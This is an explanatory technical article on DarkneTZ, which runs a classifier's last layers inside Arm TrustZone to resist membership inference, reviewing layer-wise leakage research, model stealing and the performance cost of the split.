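# Shielding the final layers of a neural network in Arm TrustZone against membership inference, and what this does for the weights

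## What is being protected, from whom, and with what hardware?

Partial shielding keeps some layers of a neural network out of reach of whoever controls the phone or other edge device running the network. The shielded layers run inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), an area of the processor whose code and data the device's main operating system can neither read nor alter. Arm TrustZone is the most common TEE on edge devices. In *DarkneTZ*, Mo, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2020) proposed shielding only the last layers, mainly to stop an attacker from finding out which records were used to train the network.

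Developers increasingly ship models to users' devices instead of running them in a data centre. Local models answer faster, work offline and keep the user's data on the device. But the model's owner does not control that device. Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *SoK*, their survey of mobile AI security, that an attacker can take the whole model off a phone by reverse-engineering the app or dumping the device's memory.

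### A classifier as a chain of layers

A classifier takes a record, say a photograph, and assigns it to one of a fixed set of classes. A neural network does this in a chain of layers. Layer $l$ multiplies the numbers from the layer before it by a table of weights, adds a list of constants (biases), and passes the result through a simple non-linear function $f$:

$$a^l = f(w^l a^{l-1} + b^l)$$

The outputs $a^l$ are the layer's activations, and $a^0$ is the record itself. In a typical image classifier the last layer is fully connected, meaning that each of its outputs depends on all of its inputs, and it turns the features computed so far into one score $z_i$ per class. The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities:

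$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. These probabilities form the confidence vector, and the class with the highest probability is the predicted label.

Training needs a measure of error, called the loss. For classifiers, this is usually the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class, so a probability of 0.67 gives a loss of about 0.40 and a probability of 0.99 gives about 0.01. The gradient describes how the loss would change with a small change in each weight, and training repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Because these adjustments are made to lower the loss on the training records in particular, a trained network tends to have lower loss on them than on new records of the same kind, and membership inference exploits this difference. When the difference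 is large, the network has overfitted.

### TrustZone and OP-TEE

TrustZone divides a chip into a normal world and a secure world. The normal world runs apps and a large operating system such as Android. The secure world runs much less software, just a trusted kernel and a few trusted applications, for jobs like managing cryptographic keys.

TrustZone separates the secure and normal worlds in hardware. According to Arm's TrustZone guide, *Learn the architecture* (2020), every memory access carries a signal that works like an extra address bit and marks the access as secure or non-secure. Normal-world software can issue only non-secure accesses, and the memory system blocks these from reaching secure memory. Secure-world software can reach both kinds of memory. Because on-chip secure memory is expensive and small, designers look for a part of the network to shield instead of shielding all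 of it. Mo and colleagues put the memory available to a TEE on edge devices at around 16 MiB.

A normal-world program cannot jump directly into secure code, so it calls a library that writes a request into shared memory and passes control to a driver in the operating system's kernel. The driver executes the secure monitor call, an instruction that takes the processor to its most privileged level. There, a small program called the secure monitor saves the state of the normal world and restores that of the secure world. The trusted kernel then invokes the right trusted application, which reads the request, carries it out and returns an answer by the same route.

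Shared memory has to be normal-world memory, because the normal world can access only that memory. When a network is split between the two worlds, an attacker can therefore read the activations that enter the secure world and the prediction that comes out. Arm also tells developers to assume that any request from the normal world may be malicious. The normal world's operating system usually decides when secure code runs, so an attacker can block the trusted application, though blocking it leaks no information.

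OP-TEE is an operating system for the secure world. It began as a proprietary product at ST-Ericsson and became open source in 2014. TrustedFirmware.org has owned it since 2019, according to OP-TEE's documentation. It implements two standard interfaces from the industry body GlobalPlatform, one for the client application in the normal world and one for the trusted application in the secure world. Mo and colleagues built DarkneTZ on OP-TEE.

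### The attacker

Mo and colleagues assume that the attacker fully controls the normal world, including its operating system. The attacker could be the phone's owner, a malicious app, or a compromised operating system. They can read the weights of every exposed layer, watch the activations as the network runs, and feed in records of their choosing, but they see only the outputs of the secure world. Mo and colleagues don't consider attacks during training, because they assume the provider trained the model safely on its own servers. The TEE here protects the provider's model from the user, whereas TEEs in the cloud usually protect a user's data from the company that runs the machine.

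An attacker can have one of three levels of access to a model. With white-box access, they see its weights, activations, gradients and outputs. With black-box access, they see only the outputs, which for a classifier normally means the full confidence vector. With label-only access, they see only the predicted class. If the network is partly shielded, the attacker has white-box access to the exposed layers and, at best, black-box access to the rest.

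All of this assumes that TrustZone itself is sound, which is generous for real phones. One documented weakness is ordinary bugs in trusted applications. In *TÄMU*, Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) built an emulator for trusted applications from commercial phones and fuzzed 30 of them, feeding them automatically generated inputs to trigger faults. They found 17 previously unknown vulnerabilities in 11 applications. A second weakness is rollback. The device checks a trusted application's signature before loading it, but an old version with a known bug still has a valid signature. An attacker with root privileges in the normal world, as in DarkneTZ, can exploit this. *Not To Be Trusted*, an account of attacks on Android TEEs, describes using those privileges to load an outdated, vulnerable trusted application on a device that did not check for newer versions.

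The model's owner also depends on other people's code because, as Arm acknowledges, the secure world now holds software from multiple vendors. Physical attacks are another weakness. In *VECODI*, a design for microcontrollers with a smaller variant of TrustZone, Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues (2026) follow the standard threat model in excluding side channels (such as leaks through timing or power use) and deliberately induced hardware faults. They also object that moving inference code into the secure world increases the amount of code that must be free of bugs. Breaking into the secure world would expose the shielded layers of any TrustZone design, including one that shields the whole network, so these weaknesses limit the security of all such designs and are of little help in deciding where to split the network.

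### Membership inference

A membership inference attack tries to determine whether a given record was in a model's training set. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) defines it as a game. A challenger trains a model, then tosses a coin to choose between a record from the training set and a fresh record from the same source. The attacker receives the chosen record with its correct label, can query the model, and has to say whether the record came from the training set.

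The simplest attack computes the model's loss on the record and labels it a member if the loss falls below some threshold. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) used a more elaborate method. They trained shadow models, which imitated the target but had known training sets, and then trained a classifier to distinguish the confidence vectors of members from those of non-members. White-box attacks work similarly but also use activations and gradients.

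Researchers measure an attack's success in several ways, which can give very different results. Accuracy is the share of all records that the attacker classifies correctly. Precision is the share of records flagged as members that are members. Recall, also called the true-positive rate, is the share of members that the attacker flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of non-members that the attacker flags. Mo and colleagues tested their attacks on CIFAR-100, a public image collection, with 5,000 members and 5,000 non-members. The table shows results for four hypothetical attackers on a test of that size.

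| Attacker | Members flagged | Non-members flagged | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision if only 10% are members |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tosses a coin | 2,500 | 2,500 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 10% |
| Flags everyone | 5,000 | 5,000 | 50% | 50% | 100% | 100% | 10% |
| Fairly good throughout | 4,000 | 1,000 | 80% | 80% | 80% | 20% | 31% |
| Sure about a few | 50 | 5 | 50.45% | 91% | 1% | 0.1% | 53% |

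The first two attackers know nothing, and both have 50% precision. On a balanced test, then, 50% precision is chance, whatever the recall. It is chance only because half the records are members. In practice the members are usually a small part of the population, and precision has to be recomputed for the actual share $p$. Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference Attacks*, do so with this formula, where TPR and FPR are the true- and false-positive rates:

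$$\text{precision} = \frac{p \times \text{TPR}}{p \times \text{TPR} + (1-p) \times \text{FPR}}$$

The last column applies it with $p$ at 10%. Precision falls from 80% to 31% for the attacker who is fairly good throughout, and from 91% to 53% for the one who is sure about a few.

Judged by accuracy, the attacker who is sure about a few people looks harmless, but it is arguably the most dangerous in the table. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate, such as 0.1%. Their example is the simple loss attack on an image classifier with 92% test accuracy. The attack reached 60% accuracy on a balanced test, but among the 1% of records with the lowest loss, where it should have been most certain of membership, it was right only 48% of the time. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it found no members. Conversely, an attack whose precision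 is close to 50% at one threshold may still identify a few members reliably at a stricter one, so an average near chance does not by itself prove that everyone in the training set is safe.

Membership matters most when it reveals something sensitive about a person. If a hospital trains a model on patients with a particular disease, knowing that someone's record was in the training set can reveal their diagnosis. Shokri and colleagues tested their attack on Texas hospital discharge records and reached over 70% accuracy. Clinical models may be more exposed than most because they often come from small cohorts that a network can largely memorise, as *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) notes.

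Jebreel and colleagues conclude from their review that existing attacks are weak privacy threats under realistic conditions. They require an attack to reach at least 95% precision when 10% of the records tested are members, against an accurate model that has not overfitted, and with a reasonable amount of computation. They also argue that when the training data cover only part of the population, an attacker cannot be certain of having found the right person, since someone else may share the attributes that the attacker knows. The threat depends heavily on how much the attacker already knows. Shokri and colleagues assume that the attacker holds the full record, which in a hospital may well be unique to one patient, while Jebreel and colleagues regard such detailed prior knowledge as contrived. An insurer or employer with access to someone's file would be closer to the attacker Shokri and colleagues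 assume than a stranger would.

### Model stealing, and why it is a separate goal

Model stealing means obtaining a model's weights, or a copy that behaves like it, without permission. Kiri and colleagues distinguish two routes. The attacker can read the model directly from storage or from memory while it runs, or can reconstruct it by sending many chosen queries and training on the answers. Against a partly shielded network, the attacker combines both routes to build a surrogate model, copying the exposed layers and using queries, perhaps with the help of a public model, to fill in the shielded ones.

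Two numbers describe how good the surrogate is. Its accuracy is the share of test records that it labels correctly, and its agreement with the original is the share on which the two give the same label, right or wrong. If the original is 80% accurate and the surrogate 78%, their agreement can range from 58%, when they never err on the same record, to 98%, when the surrogate repeats all of the original's errors. A thief who wants a free product cares mostly about accuracy, while one who wants to study and exploit the original's mistakes needs agreement. Neither number has a fixed chance level like the 50% of a balanced membership test, so the sensible comparison is with whole-model shielding, where every layer runs in the TEE and only labels come out. A partial design protects the weights equally well if the exposed layers do not help the thief build a better surrogate.

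A model can keep its training data private or its weights confidential without doing both. Shokri and colleagues attacked models on Google's and Amazon's prediction services, which customers could query but not download. For models trained on retail transactions, they inferred whether a record was in the training set with a median accuracy of 94% on Google's service and 74% on Amazon's, without access to the weights. Conversely, a company could train a model with differential privacy, which adds random noise to obscure the influence of any one record, and then publish the weights. Anyone could copy that model, but with enough noise they would learn little about who was in the training set. The noise would also make the model less accurate.

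Research on protecting models has leaned towards preventing theft. Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting On-Device AI Inference*, reviewed 71 works and found that half of the defences address intellectual property, compared with about a quarter of the attack papers. But Kiri and colleagues complain that many designs that split a network between the two worlds overlook attackers who reconstruct the model by querying it. Mo and colleagues name protecting the training data and protecting the weights as goals, but they tested DarkneTZ only against membership inference attacks. Their precision and recall figures are therefore evidence about the training data. Supporting a claim about the weights would require an experiment in which someone tries to copy the model.

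## Do the last layers leak the most about the training set?

DarkneTZ relies on the claim that a neural network's late layers hold more information specific to its training data than its early layers do. In an image classifier, the early layers respond to edges, corners and colours. Almost every photograph contains these, so the early layers behave much the same on training images as on new ones. The late layers connect more abstract features with particular classes, and there the network can lower its training loss by learning quirks of individual training images that don't help it classify new ones. Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr (2018), in *Comprehensive Privacy Analysis of Deep Learning*, add that the later layers have more capacity to store such detail.

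Leino and Fredrikson (2019), in *Stolen Memories*, give an example of a network learning a quirk of its training data. They trained the network to recognise faces, and one training photograph of Tony Blair had a distinctive pink background. The network relied mostly on Blair's face in test photographs of him, but on the background in this one. A pink background doesn't indicate who is in a picture, so a network that uses one to identify Blair was probably trained on that photograph.

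If the late layers contain most of these quirks, a secure world with room for only a few layers should hold the late ones. Researchers have tested whether they do by attacking one layer at a time and by measuring how readily each layer overfits.

### Attacking one layer at a time

Nasr and colleagues built a white-box attack that can use any layer. The attacker runs a record through the network and collects each layer's activations, the confidence vector and the loss. The attacker then uses back-propagation, which computes gradients from the last layer back to the first, to get the gradient of the loss for each layer's weights. Each of these items goes into its own small neural network, along with the record's correct label. A final network combines the results into an estimated probability that the record is in the training set.

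They expected the gradients to be the most useful information for the attack. Training adjusts the weights until the loss on the training records can hardly fall further, so a member's gradient ends up close to zero. A new record did not influence the weights, so its gradient is usually larger. They argue that because a network can have millions of weights and far fewer training records, gradients can separate members from non-members even when the predictions look alike.

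To train the attack networks for CIFAR-100, Nasr and colleagues gave the attacker 25,000 of the 50,000 training images and 5,000 non-members, then tested the attack on 5,000 more of each. The target was AlexNet, an image classifier with five convolutional layers, which scan an image with small filters, and one fully connected layer at the end. The table shows the attack's accuracy when it used one layer at a time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

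| Layer attacked | Using the layer's output | Using the gradient of its weights |
|---|---|---|
| Last | 74.6% | 75.1% |
| Second to last | 74.1% | 74.6% |
| Third to last | 72.9% | 73.5% |
| Fourth to last | – | 72.6% |
| All of these combined | 74.6% | 75.15% |

Both columns fall in the predicted order, but only slightly. With 10,000 test records, each figure has a sampling error of about 0.4 percentage points, so the half-point gap between the last two layers could be chance. The 1.7-point gap between the last layer's output and the third to last is harder to attribute to chance. Combining layers added almost nothing, and Nasr and colleagues conclude that the last layer's output already contains the membership information in the layers before it.

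This AlexNet was also an easy target, because it classified 99% of its training images correctly but only 44% of new ones. Leino and Fredrikson describe a naive attack that labels a record a member whenever the model classifies it correctly. Against this network, it would flag about 99% of members and 44% of non-members, giving an accuracy of 77.5%, which is higher than every figure in the table. The more elaborate attack therefore missed some of the membership information in the predicted label alone, so its scores are better read as lower bounds on what each layer reveals.

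The attack did not depend on knowing half the training set. Nasr and colleagues also tried a version in which the attacker had a mixture of members and non-members without knowing which were which. This version sorted the records into two clusters, labelled the one with smaller gradients as members, and reached 75.0% on the same AlexNet.

They did not repeat the layer-by-layer comparison on their other networks, but they did compare outputs with gradients. Giving the attacker the hidden layers' outputs as well as the confidence vector raised accuracy by at most 0.4 points on any of five models. Gradients helped more:

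| Model and data | Confidence vector only | Gradients |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, CIFAR-100 | 74.2% | 75.1% |
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 62.2% | 64.3% |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 67.7% | 74.3% |
| Fully connected, Texas hospital records | 63.0% | 68.3% |
| Fully connected, Purchase100 (shopping records) | 67.6% | 73.4% |

The DenseNet result needs some caution, because the paper's introduction gives 54.5% for the attack on the confidence vector. Even so, gradients reveal much more about DenseNet's training set than about ResNet's, although the two networks have similar gaps between training and test accuracy (18 points for DenseNet and 16 for ResNet). DenseNet has 25.6 million parameters and ResNet has 1.7 million, which fits the idea that spare capacity lets a network memorise. The comparison also means that a small gap between training and test accuracy does not guarantee protection against an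 attacker who can read the weights.

### Overfitting one layer on purpose

A year before DarkneTZ, Mo, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Characterizing and Limiting Information Exposure in DNN Layers*, tried to score each layer's risk without running an attack. They split a training set into a private half and a non-private half and trained a network on the private half. Then they took one layer at a time, froze all the others, and continued training that layer in two different ways:

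- on the private half only, which encourages the layer to overfit to it;
- on both halves, which encourages the layer to treat them alike.

For each resulting network they computed the generalization error $\epsilon$, which here means the average loss on the non-private half minus the average loss on the private half. Writing $\epsilon_s$ for the network whose layer saw only the private half and $\epsilon_b$ for the one whose layer saw both, they defined the layer's risk as

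$$R = \frac{\epsilon_s - \epsilon_b}{\epsilon_s}$$

Suppose training a layer on the private half alone leaves an error of 0.80, and training it on both halves leaves 0.30. The layer's risk is then the difference of 0.50 divided by 0.80, or about 0.63. A layer that makes no difference to the error has a risk of zero.

They applied this to VGG-7, a small network that they describe as six convolutional layers followed by one fully connected layer. The risk was lowest in the first layer and rose through the convolutional layers. The last convolutional layer had the highest risk, at 0.63 on MNIST (handwritten digits), 0.63 on Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothes) and 0.5 on CIFAR-10 (photographs in ten classes). The layers ranked in almost the same order on all three datasets, which suggests that a designer might be able to choose where to split a network without measuring each dataset separately.

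The result supports shielding late layers. However, the peak was in the sixth of seven layers, so a design that shielded only the fully connected layer would leave the riskiest layer by this measure in the normal world.

It is also unclear how closely the measure tracks an attacker's success. The formula compares two altered networks, not the one the provider would ship. A high score means that further training of that layer can greatly widen or narrow the gap between the two halves. The score is therefore closer to a measure of how much the layer could memorise than of how much it already has. Mo and colleagues left testing the measure against actual white-box attacks to future work.

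### A much steeper drop

In *Investigating Privacy Attacks in the Gray-Box Setting to Enhance Collaborative Learning Schemes*, Mazzone, Everts and colleagues (2024) aimed to let several organisations train a shared network while encrypting only the layers that leak the most, since encrypting every layer is slow. To choose those layers, they ran the attack of Nasr and colleagues against each layer separately, mostly on fully connected networks.

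The last layer leaked more than the earlier layers by a far wider margin than on AlexNet. On Purchase100, the attack reached 55.12% using the second-to-last layer's output and 90.10% using the last layer's. On MNIST, the figures were 50.81% and 64.49%. Using gradients again improved the attack. Combining layers again added little, and attacking the first, third and fourth layers together was not much better than attacking the fourth alone.

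Mazzone and colleagues deliberately made their models vulnerable by training some of them on reduced datasets. This probably explains part of the contrast with Nasr and colleagues, whose attack on the output of a Purchase100 network with the same hidden-layer sizes reached only 67.6%. Mazzone and colleagues point out that organisations often have little data, so the setting is plausible. But it means that how high the last layer scored is a poor guide to carefully trained models.

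The earlier layers may have scored low because they contain little membership information, or because the attack failed to find it. A confidence vector shows directly how well the network fits the correct class, but the second-to-last layer of the Purchase100 network gives the attacker 128 unlabeled numbers, and the attack has to learn which patterns in them indicate membership. In the experiments on AlexNet, the attack improved from 73.2% to 75.1% when the attacker had more known records to learn from, so a weak result might improve with more records. An average of 50.81% also doesn't rule out a few confident identifications.

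Which layers are sensitive also depends on what the attacker wants. Mazzone and colleagues studied model inversion, in which an attacker reconstructs training examples or a typical member of a class. The inversion attacks they considered work by adjusting a made-up input, which requires the gradient of the loss with respect to that input. This gradient passes through the first layer, so hiding that layer blocks the attacks. For property inference, where the attacker looks for incidental facts about the training records, they found no stable pattern. The first fully connected layer of a face classifier gave the attacker 95% accuracy in one run and 53% in the next, after they retrained the same network. The argument for shielding the last layers is therefore specific to membership inference.

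### Evidence that the information is spread out

Leino and Fredrikson reached a different conclusion about combining layers. Their attacker knows none of the training set but has other records of the same kind. The attacker looks for features that the target model uses in an unusual way, like the pink background.

In its simplest form, the attack works on the last layer. The attacker passes their own records through the target's earlier layers and trains a proxy last layer on the resulting activations. The proxy and the real last layer then receive exactly the same features, but only the real one trained on the private records. For class $y$, the attack subtracts the proxy's weights from the real ones and applies the difference to the record's activations $z$:

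$$m^y(z) = \sigma\big((\hat{W}_y - \tilde{W}_y) \cdot z + (\hat{b}_y - \tilde{b}_y)\big)$$

$\hat{W}_y$ and $\hat{b}_y$ are the target's weights and bias for class $y$, $\tilde{W}_y$ and $\tilde{b}_y$ are the proxy's, and $\sigma$ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. If the target weights "pink background" much more heavily towards Blair than the proxy does, a photograph with a pink background scores as a likely member.

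For earlier layers, the rest of the network is more than a simple table of weights, so the attack instead uses each feature's influence on the final output, which it estimates from gradients. Another model then learns how to combine the predictions from all the layers.

Leino and Fredrikson tested an attack that combines information from multiple layers of LeNet, a small convolutional network, using four image collections. It substantially outperformed the best single-layer attack on all four. On MNIST, its advantage over chance was greater than the sum of the single-layer attacks' advantages. They conclude that layers throughout the network contribute to the leak.

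This is hard to reconcile with the AlexNet result, where combining layers gained at most 0.05 points. The difference in method seems a better explanation than overfitting. Nasr and colleagues fed activations and gradients to a general-purpose attack network, whereas Leino and Fredrikson compared how the target uses each feature with how another model would use it. Severe overfitting might have made AlexNet's output so revealing that combining layers could add nothing, but Leino and Fredrikson's CIFAR-100 network was also overfitted, with 98% training accuracy and 31% test accuracy, and combining layers still helped.

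Other work also makes it hard to attribute membership leakage to one end of a network. *On Active Privacy Auditing in Supervised Fine-tuning for White-Box Language Models* (2024) reports that the last layer's output leaked most in fine-tuned language models, but that attacks using different sets of layers got different records right, so the other layers were not entirely redundant. DeAlcala and colleagues (2024) report the opposite order, with more signal near the input.

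In *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023) studied memorisation instead of attacks. They reset individual layers of a trained network to earlier values and checked whether it could still classify unusual training examples correctly. The layers that mattered were generally not the final ones, and most of the memorisation occurred in a small number of neurons in various layers. Memorising an example is related to revealing its membership but is not the same, because an early layer might store the detail needed for a correct answer while the effect becomes easy to see only at the output.

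In newer attacks, the membership signal is still stronger in later layers, but these attacks also detect leakage that a simple reading of the activations misses. *LeakBoost* (Taub, Grabovski and colleagues, 2026) starts with an image of random noise and adjusts it until it produces nearly the same activations as the record in question. It then gives this synthetic image, instead of the original, to an existing membership attack. This raised the AUC from between 0.53 and 0.62 to between 0.81 and 0.88. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen member gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-member, so 0.5 is chance. Matching activations in deeper layers worked best, and most of the improvement came when the existing attack was based on gradients. Individual layers that have so far scored close to chance may also leak much more under this kind of attack.

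### Does an attacker need the weights at all?

There is a theoretical argument that the location of the information hardly matters. Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2019), in *White-box vs Black-box*, claim that the best possible membership attack needs only the model's loss on the record. Their argument starts with an assumption about training. Because training involves randomness, the same records could produce many different sets of weights $\theta$. They assume that the probability of each is

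$$P(\theta \mid z_1, \dots, z_n) \propto e^{-\frac{1}{T}\sum_i \ell(\theta, z_i)}$$

where $\ell(\theta, z_i)$ is the loss on training record $z_i$, and the temperature $T$ sets how random the training is. Weights with a low total loss are the most likely.

Now add one more record, $z$, to the training set. This multiplies the expression by $e^{-\ell(\theta,z)/T}$, apart from a constant that is the same for all weights. Membership of $z$ therefore affects the probability of a particular $\theta$ only through the loss of $\theta$ on $z$. Once the attacker knows that loss, the weights have nothing to add. The best attack computes

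$$s = \frac{\tau(z) - \ell(\theta, z)}{T}$$

where $\tau(z)$ is the typical loss on $z$ of models that never trained on it. If members and non-members are equally common, and the attacker knows the rest of the training set, the probability of membership is $1/(1+e^{-s})$. Take a temperature of 1 and a record whose typical loss is 1.2. If the target's loss on it is only 0.2, then $s$ is 1 and the probability is 73%. An easy record with a typical loss of 0.2 would get 50%, because any decent model would do as well on it.

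Suri, Zhang and Evans (2024), in *Do Parameters Reveal More than Loss for Membership Inference?*, dispute the starting assumption. Networks normally train by stochastic gradient descent, which takes steps of a definite size on small random batches of records. The formula above instead describes a process that adds carefully chosen noise to steps that shrink towards zero. Suri and colleagues derived the distribution of weights for stochastic gradient descent and found that it depends on more than the loss.

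Their optimal score combines the loss with terms that require the weights. Two of those terms have nearly all the effect. Both use the record's gradient $\nabla\ell$ and the Hessian $H$, a matrix of second derivatives that describes how the loss curves around the trained weights. One is the squared length of $H^{-1}\nabla\ell$, which indicates how strongly the record would influence the weights. The other measures whether that influence aligns with the combined influence of the remaining training records.

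They turned this score into an attack and compared it with LiRA, an attack by Carlini and colleagues. LiRA compares the target model's loss on a record with the losses of many reference models trained with and without that record. On Purchase100, the new attack had an AUC of 0.703, against 0.644 for LiRA. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it found 7.5% of members, while LiRA found 1.0%. The new attack also did slightly better than LiRA on Fashion-MNIST, but LiRA did better on a task of sorting digits into odd and even, with an AUC of 0.568 against 0.542.

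The attack needs every training record except the one in question, which makes it more useful to auditors than to attackers. That knowledge might have explained its success, so Suri and colleagues gave the same knowledge to an attack that uses the loss but not the weights. On a smaller version of Purchase100, that attack reached 0.737 and theirs 0.791, which suggests that access to the weights helped. Their main experiments used tiny networks, one with just six hidden neurons, because the Hessian of a large network takes too much computation to calculate exactly. Their derivation also assumes, for instance, that removing one record leaves the curvature unchanged.

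Together with the gradient results of Nasr and colleagues, this makes it hard to maintain that the loss is always enough. But even if Sablayrolles and colleagues were right that the weights add nothing for an attacker who already has the loss, their theorem would not show that exposed layers are safe. An attacker facing a shielded last layer may not have the loss, and the theorem does not establish how much such an attacker could learn from the exposed layers.

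The theorem implies that hiding layers does not protect against membership inference if the device returns the full confidence vector, because anyone who knows the record's label can compute the loss from that vector.

### The largest leak need not be most of the leak

Partial shielding works only if the exposed layers reveal little, so a correct ranking of the layers is not enough. Experiments by Nasr and colleagues and by Mazzone and colleagues give the same ranking but differ sharply on how much the exposed layers reveal. The table's final column divides the second-to-last layer's margin over 50% by the last layer's.

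| Attack on layer outputs | Second to last | Last | Share of the margin that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nasr and colleagues, AlexNet on CIFAR-100 | 74.1% | 74.6% | 98% |
| Mazzone and colleagues, Purchase100 | 55.12% | 90.10% | 13% |
| Mazzone and colleagues, MNIST | 50.81% | 64.49% | 6% |

The last layer leaks the most in every row. Shielding it would have removed almost all of this particular attacker's advantage on MNIST but almost none on AlexNet. The AlexNet row is more relevant to a provider with a convolutional image classifier, since the other two rows come from fully connected networks.

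If earlier layers already contain the information in the last layer's output, an attacker who can't see the last layer can use the earlier ones instead. If the layers hold different clues about membership, as Leino and Fredrikson found, shielding the last layers hides only some of them. The design works best when the earlier layers are uninformative, and so far the best evidence that they are comes from small networks under a single type of attack.

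There is one respect in which the layer tables understate the benefit of shielding. Gradients flow backwards through the network. For a last layer $L$ followed by a softmax, the gradients of the last two sets of weights begin like this:

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w^L} = (p - y)\,(a^{L-1})^\top, \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial a^{L-1}} = (w^L)^\top (p - y)$$

Here $p$ is the confidence vector, $y$ is a list with a 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and $a^{L-1}$ are the penultimate activations. Back-propagation passes the expression on the right to the earlier layers. This expression contains the last layer's weights $w^L$, so an attacker without them cannot compute the exact gradient for any exposed layer. Nasr and colleagues assumed access to the whole network when they obtained 74.6%, 73.5% and 72.6% from the gradients of AlexNet's earlier layers, and Leino and Fredrikson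 assumed the same for their attacks on early layers. Shielding the last layer therefore weakens attacks on layers that remain exposed.

The expression on the left is not protected in this way, because it depends only on the penultimate activations, which the attacker can read in the normal world, and the confidence vector. If the device returns that vector, the attacker can compute the shielded layer's gradient without seeing its weights. On AlexNet, this layer's gradient was the most revealing.

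An attacker could also train a substitute last layer on the exposed features, much as Leino and Fredrikson's attacker trains a proxy, and send gradients back through it. How much this recovers depends on how closely the substitute resembles the original. Attacks on a complete network can't measure that, so it has to be tested by attacking the split network with the last layers inaccessible.

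## How does DarkneTZ split a network, and what does it cost?

DarkneTZ cuts a network of $L$ layers after layer $l$, which the model's owner chooses. Layers 1 to $l$ run in the normal world, and layers $l+1$ to $L$ run in the secure world. A client application handles the exposed layers, and a trusted application handles the shielded ones. Mo and colleagues built both on Darknet, a neural network library written in C. Darknet depends on few other libraries, so it fits in the secure world's small memory.

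### One prediction, step by step

Before the first prediction, the shielded layers must reach the device in a form that the normal world can't read. The device's manufacturer can install them in advance. Mo and colleagues also outline a way to send them later over a network. The provider's server and the device agree on a secret key, and the device proves through remote attestation that it is running unmodified software. They didn't measure this step because it happens only once per model version.

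The client application builds the network and loads the exposed layers' weights into normal memory. It also passes the shielded layers, still encrypted, to the trusted application, which decrypts them with a key from the secure world's storage and keeps them in secure memory. An attacker in the normal world can copy the encrypted layers but can't use them without the key. The attacker can still learn the shape of the shielded layers, because DarkneTZ's configuration file describes the whole network's architecture, as Yang, Ramshankar and colleagues (2024) point out in *Securing Deep Neural Networks on Edge from Membership Inference Attacks*.

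A prediction then takes four steps:

1. The client application runs the record $a^0$ through layers 1 to $l$ in the normal world.
2. It writes the resulting activations $a^l$ to a buffer in shared memory and calls the trusted application.
3. The trusted application copies $a^l$ into secure memory and runs layers $l+1$ to $L$.
4. It normalizes the output and returns it through shared memory.

Each layer on either side of the cut still computes $a^k = f(w^k a^{k-1} + b^k)$. The split changes only where the arithmetic happens, so the network predicts the same classes as before. Normalizing the output can mean returning less than the full confidence vector, such as only the most likely class, to reveal less about membership.

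DarkneTZ can also fine-tune a model on the device by continuing its training on new records. The trusted application receives the correct label, computes the loss and sends a gradient to the client application in the normal world, which uses it to update the weights of the exposed layers. An attacker without the shielded weights could not compute this gradient exactly, so fine-tuning exposes information that inference does not. To save the result, the trusted application encrypts its updated layers and passes them back for storage.

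### The test bed, and what counts as a layer

Mo and colleagues measured DarkneTZ's overhead on a HiKey 960, a development board with eight Arm processor cores and 4 GB of memory, which they consider comparable to a mobile phone. It had 16 MiB of secure memory, 14 MiB for the trusted application and 2 MiB for OP-TEE. The shared buffer used 2 MiB of normal memory. They fixed the faster cores at 903 MHz instead of their usual 2,362 MHz because the board otherwise changes speed as it heats up. They ran each configuration 20 times.

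The researchers used two groups of image classifiers. The first was AlexNet and VGG-7, each trained on CIFAR-100 and on ImageNet Tiny, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes. Starting from the output, they shielded more and more layers of these networks until the secure memory was full. The second group was six networks trained on the full ImageNet collection, which has 1,000 classes. These networks ranged in size from Tiny Darknet, at 4 MB, to a version of Darknet-53, at 159 MB. The researchers shielded only the very end of each one, because the last layers of models with so many classes can exceed the available memory.

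Darknet counts the softmax and the cost function (its name for the loss) as layers, although neither has any weights. In the paper's plots of CPU time, one shielded layer means the softmax and the cost function together. Two also includes the fully connected layer, and three or more includes convolutional layers as well. On the six ImageNet networks, the shielded part was the cost function plus either the softmax or a pooling layer, which condenses groups of activations and also has no weights.

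The lowest published costs are therefore for hiding the confidence vector and the loss. They don't include hiding any weights.

### What the split costs in CPU time

| In the secure world | Task | Effect on CPU time |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax and cost function | One-off inference, AlexNet and VGG-7 | About 3% more |
| Softmax or pooling, and cost function | Inference, six ImageNet networks | Under 2% more |
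| Softmax and cost function | Training, AlexNet and VGG-7 | Negligible |
| As many layers as fit | Training, AlexNet and VGG-7 | About 10% more |
| As many layers as fit | One-off inference, AlexNet and VGG-7 | Up to 10 times as much |

The abstract of the DarkneTZ paper gives an overhead of "up to 10%" for a full TEE but leaves out that this figure is for training. For a single prediction with a full TEE, the body of the paper reports an increase of up to 10×. Phones mostly use trained models to make predictions, so the larger figure is the relevant one for an app that starts DarkneTZ, classifies one photograph and closes it.

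Mo and colleagues attribute the increase mainly to start-up, because each one-off prediction has to load the TEE libraries, create the trusted application and allocate secure memory. On CIFAR-100, CPU time rose from roughly 0.1 to 0.6 seconds. Nearly all of the increase was in kernel mode, which in their measurements includes time spent in the secure world. They propose loading the trusted application before the user needs it. They say further predictions with the same loaded model take no additional CPU time, but they do not report separate timings for them.

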